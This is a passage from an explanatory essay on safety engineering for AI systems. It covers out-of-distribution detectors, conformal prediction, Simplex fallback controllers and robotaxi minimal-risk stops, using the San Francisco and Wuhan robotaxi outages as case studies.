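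In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu and colleagues use the overall size of the raw scores $z_k$ as well:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is about −10 for the empty hall and −2 for the steam, and a higher energy counts as less familiar. This works only if the network produces smaller scores for strange pictures, which training doesn't guarantee.

Another approach measures how far a new picture is from the training pictures. Near its output, a network has condensed each picture into a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers called features. The developers store the features of the training pictures and flag a new picture if its features are far from all of them. But if the network has learned to ignore the sliver of grey overalls beside the grey panel, the picture with the hidden worker will have almost the same features as a picture of an ordinary panel,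 so the distance will be small.

Researchers test such detectors by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Detectors have improved mainly on inputs that look obviously strange. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5*. With an ImageNet classifier, the highest-probability score had an AUROC of about 85% for pictures very different from the training categories, but only 76% for similar ones. The energy score reached about 89% and 76%, and a variant that first removes most of the smaller values inside the network reached 96% and 78%.

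These tests mostly check whether a picture shows a new category of object. The crouching worker belongs to a known category and is unusual only in posture and surroundings. A detector that flags every unusual view of a person would also stop the arm for many pictures that the classifier handles correctly.

### Why no detector catches everything

If a new condition produces only pictures that the detector accepts as familiar, the detector will always miss it. Any detector that ever lets the arm move must accept some pictures, so such a condition is always possible. Concept drift is an example, because the pictures don't change.

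Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no method is guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs better than chance without assumptions about which ones matter. Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that learning a good detector for every case is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. They also identified narrower settings where it is possible.

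Detectors can still be useful despite the proofs, since steam may well look different enough to trigger an alarm. But a detector's test results apply only to the kinds of unusual input its developers tried, and they can't list every situation to test, just as the system's designers couldn't list every situation it would meet.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Among a million pictures, it produces

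$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.05 = 49{,}995 \text{ false alarms}$$

That is more than 500 false alarms for each true one. With the camera taking ten pictures a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and the factory would soon switch it off. The developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% to get as many true alarms as false ones. However, a stricter threshold usually misses more unfamiliar inputs.

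Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if errors were independent. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a harmless reflection that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. With independent errors, the false alarm rate would fall to $0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$ and the detection rate to $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$, leaving about 1.5 false alarms per true one. Adding a second sensor of a different type makes the errors more independent.

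The consequences of an alarm matter as much as its frequency. Many false alarms are acceptable if the detector only saves the picture for an engineer to look at later, but not if each one halts a production line.

### When to abstain

A system abstains when it declines to give an answer and leaves the decision to something else. For the arm, this means stopping. If $p$ is the probability that a person is near, $C_m$ the cost of missing them and $C_s$ the cost of an unnecessary stop, the arm should stop when

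$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_s$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a stop, the arm should stop whenever $p$ is above about 0.0001. But this rule depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. An overconfident network might put $p$ at 0.00001 despite the hidden worker, and the arm would keep moving.

Conformal prediction, a method that Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed, sets a threshold without trusting the network's probabilities. The developers collect $n$ new pictures of workers that they haven't used in training. They calculate a score for each, here 1 minus the output for "person", and sort the scores from smallest to largest. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of workers, they take the score in position

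$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 999 pictures and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is position 990. If the score at that position is 0.7, the arm stops whenever the output for "person" is 0.3 or more.

The guarantee holds if the next worker's picture comes from the same source as the 999 others, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 99% chance of falling within the first 990, however bad the network is. A bad network gets a lower threshold and stops the arm more often. With many labels, the same method returns a set that contains the right label at the chosen rate, and a system can abstain when the set has more than one label.

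The 99% is an average over workers and over possible collections of 999 pictures. For one particular collection, the true miss rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The average can also hide failures in the case the developers worry about. If one worker picture in 200 shows someone crouching behind a panel, the software can miss all of these and half a per cent of the rest, and still satisfy the guarantee. To guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the developers would need at least 9,999 pictures.

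The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the pictures are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Once steam fills the hall, the new picture no longer has an equal chance of taking each position, so the guarantee no longer covers it. Consecutive video frames also violate the assumption, even when there is no steam.

There are partial repairs. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to the calibration pictures that resemble the new conditions. That requires knowing how much more common each kind of picture has become, and no weighting helps if none of the 999 pictures contains steam. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the target after each answer:

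$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each miss makes the system more cautious, and the long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ even if conditions keep changing. This suits a forecast of tomorrow's demand for belts, where the truth arrives the next day. A system that learns of a miss because the arm has hit someone has learned too late.

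### A simple controller that can take over

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs the machine as long as a simple, thoroughly checked controller could still bring it to safety. A switch monitors the machine's state and hands over control while the simple controller can still do so. The switch doesn't need to recognise what is strange about the situation. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws.

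In the factory, the complex controller is the AI that plans the arm's movements, and the simple one applies the brakes. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object. Suppose the arm moves at speed $v$, the scanner and brakes need a time $\tau$ to respond, the arm then slows at a rate $a$, and a person can walk towards it at speed $w$. The switch has to act while the distance is still at least

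$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

For $v = 1.5$ m/s, $\tau = 0.1$ s, $a = 5$ m/s² and $w = 1.6$ m/s, the distance is about 1.02 metres. The rule works for a worker in a white jacket, a visitor without a vest or an animal, because it does not classify the object. If steam reflects the laser, the arm stops unnecessarily, but nobody gets hurt.

This protection covers only the hazards in the formula. It doesn't help if the arm drops a sheet of glass, or if the worker is crouching behind a panel that blocks the laser too. It also requires a state that is reliably safe. A stationary arm is usually safe, but whether a stationary car is safe depends on the traffic around it.

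### Stopping a car and calling a person

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 system can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, but a level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

A driver needs time to look up and understand the scene before taking over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A car at 70 mph covers roughly 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Handing over is therefore reasonable when the car can announce it well in advance, as at the end of a motorway, but it is a poor response to an object that has just fallen off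 a lorry.

Steimers and Schneider recommend asking a person to check when the system's uncertainty is high, but add that a robot arm would first have to move to a safe state. Robotaxis likewise stop first, then contact a remote assistant.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Engadget reports that sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a rear-end collision, and one that stops in front of a fire station may delay a fire engine. The minimal risk condition therefore depends on the place and moment, and the car has to identify it in a situation it has just failed to interpret.

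### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's engineers had considered dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at intersections for answers.

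Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as stops of two minutes or more and reports that about 70 remote assistants served some 3,000 cars nationwide.

A rough model shows how a system that copes every day can jam. Suppose $N$ cars each drive for $Z$ minutes between requests and then wait $W$ minutes for an answer. If the assistants are always busy and answer $\mu$ requests a minute, then $N = \mu(Z+W)$, so

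$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - Z$$

If all 70 assistants are available and each request takes one minute, they can handle 70 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 800 cars that each ask once an hour make about 13 requests a minute. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving, the wait grows to $800/70 - 5 \approx 6.4$ minutes. The request rates and handling time are invented, since Waymo hasn't published its own. By the same formula, doubling the number of assistants or having the cars ask every 20 minutes would nearly remove the queue.

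Waymo says it did some of both. It gave the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively", and told the city it had improved its staffing for major incidents. Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but each request was also a safety check. The company introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they became a hazard as the fleet grew.

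The next layers of help were overloaded too. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free the cars in a particular order. An assistant who deals with each car separately can't easily tell which one needs to move first.

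Waymo could have withdrawn the fleet sooner. It told the city's supervisors that it hadn't paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems partly right, but the two kinds of failure are hard to separate because the software determined how often the cars requested help.

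### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Carscoops (2026) reports around 200 stopped robotaxis and several collisions.

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. AP reports that one passenger told Chinese media that a screen displayed a message saying staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Another sat for almost two hours on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report. He called the police after he couldn't get through on the emergency button or the car's telephone.

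Reports conflict on why the cars stopped. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that relays Nikkei Asia and Reuters, attributes the same account to a preliminary investigation. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, says without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimum-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. The first explanation has somewhat better support, but Baidu had still not published a cause in early September.

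If the cars did lose their connection, the fallback worked as designed and caused the danger. If engineers sent the command, the cars were not responding to an unfamiliar scene. In either case, one stopped car would have been a nuisance, but it became an emergency because a hundred stopped at once and needed the same few staff.

A company that plans for average demand can have too few rescue crews when many cars fail at once. Suppose each of 800 cars needs a crew 1% of the time. If the cars fail independently, about eight need help at any moment, and 20 crews will almost always be enough. If a single shared fault stops all 800 cars 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but the company needs 800 crews when the fault occurs. Common software, a common network and a common power grid all make simultaneous failures more likely.

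Regulators have begun to address this dependence. China's draft safety standard allowed remote assistance but required a car to reach safety with its own systems if communication or remote help failed, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, an article by an outside contributor to a Chinese business newspaper. The final version takes effect in July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that it sets rules for when and how cars carry out minimum-risk strategies, and requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human. The cars in Wuhan also needed to be able to reach the roadside without help, because a car that can operate without the network might still stop in a traffic lane.

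A California law required robotaxi companies to be able, by July 2026, to connect emergency services with a human operator within 30 seconds. It would be more useful to test compliance in a simulated city-wide outage, with every car, assistant and telephone line in use at once, than on a quiet day, when testing is easy.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Steimers and Schneider borrow market monitoring from medical devices, whose makers must monitor products after sale because nobody can test every interaction with the human body. For the factory camera, monitoring starts with the operational design domain. The software can log the light level, the blur and the speed of the arm, and warn the operator when any of them leaves its stated range. It can also record alarms, abstentions and emergency stops. The share of events that have occurred only once, which it can record too, estimates how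 much is still missing from the log.

Labels are harder to obtain. Nobody checks millions of pictures for missed workers, so a failure that causes no alarm or injury can go unnoticed. One remedy is to compare the software's detections with the laser scanner's and have a person examine the cases where they disagree. This finds workers that only one of the two missed.

Other companies can learn from an incident only if somebody reports it in useful detail. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its summary, which an AI generated from news coverage, records the number of cars and that nobody was injured, but gives no cause beyond a system failure. In San Francisco, Waymo at first refused to disclose how many stoppages it had, calling the number a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company, according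 to The Voice of San Francisco. Collision reports alone would have left out most of these events, so a reporting rule for fleets should include long stoppages and failed requests for help.

After an incident, narrowing the design domain is often the fastest response, as when Waymo kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. Baidu's Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August 2026 only in outlying districts, away from the crowded centre, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). On simpler roads, cars meet fewer surprises and do less harm if they stop. But restricting cars to these roads doesn't remove a fault in the network or in the company's procedures. The cause hasn't been published, so outsiders can't judge whether Baidu fixed it.

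### What an update can break

Training a model on pictures of the latest failure changes parameters that it also uses for everything else. Suppose the old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 9,600. That gain could come from correcting 100 errors and making no new ones, or from correcting 300 and making 200 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) calls the new errors negative flips. For workers who have learned how the arm behaves, 200 unfamiliar errors may be worse than 100 familiar ones that they know to avoid. Written rules can interact badly too, as when an update to Waymo's predictions made its cars pass stopped school buses.

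Developers therefore need to compare the versions picture by picture, and repeat the old tests as well as the new one. By the $3/n$ rule, they need about 30,000 pictures without a negative flip to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is affected. The tests should include every past incident, along with variations that the developers kept out of training, so that a model can't pass by memorising the picture of the burst pipe.

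Much of the surrounding safety equipment needs retesting as well. A certificate applies to one set of parameters, so a verifier has to prove it again after an update. The conformal threshold depends on the old model's scores, so the developers have to recalculate it, preferably with new pictures. The detector's alarm threshold has to change for the same reason. An update that makes the model more confident could stop the detector from raising alarms even though nothing in the hall has changed.

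Before release, a company can run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives live pictures but controls nothing, and examine the cases in which its decisions differ from the old version's. This tests the new version on current conditions without exposing anyone to it. But the new version's decisions don't affect the pictures it receives. If it decides to stop the arm and the old version doesn't, the next picture still shows the arm moving, so the test can't reveal errors that build up over several decisions.

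A company can catch some problems with an update by installing it on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore. If the old version has a known dangerous fault, this delay leaves the other machines running with it, so the company may reasonably restrict where the machines operate while it tests the repair.
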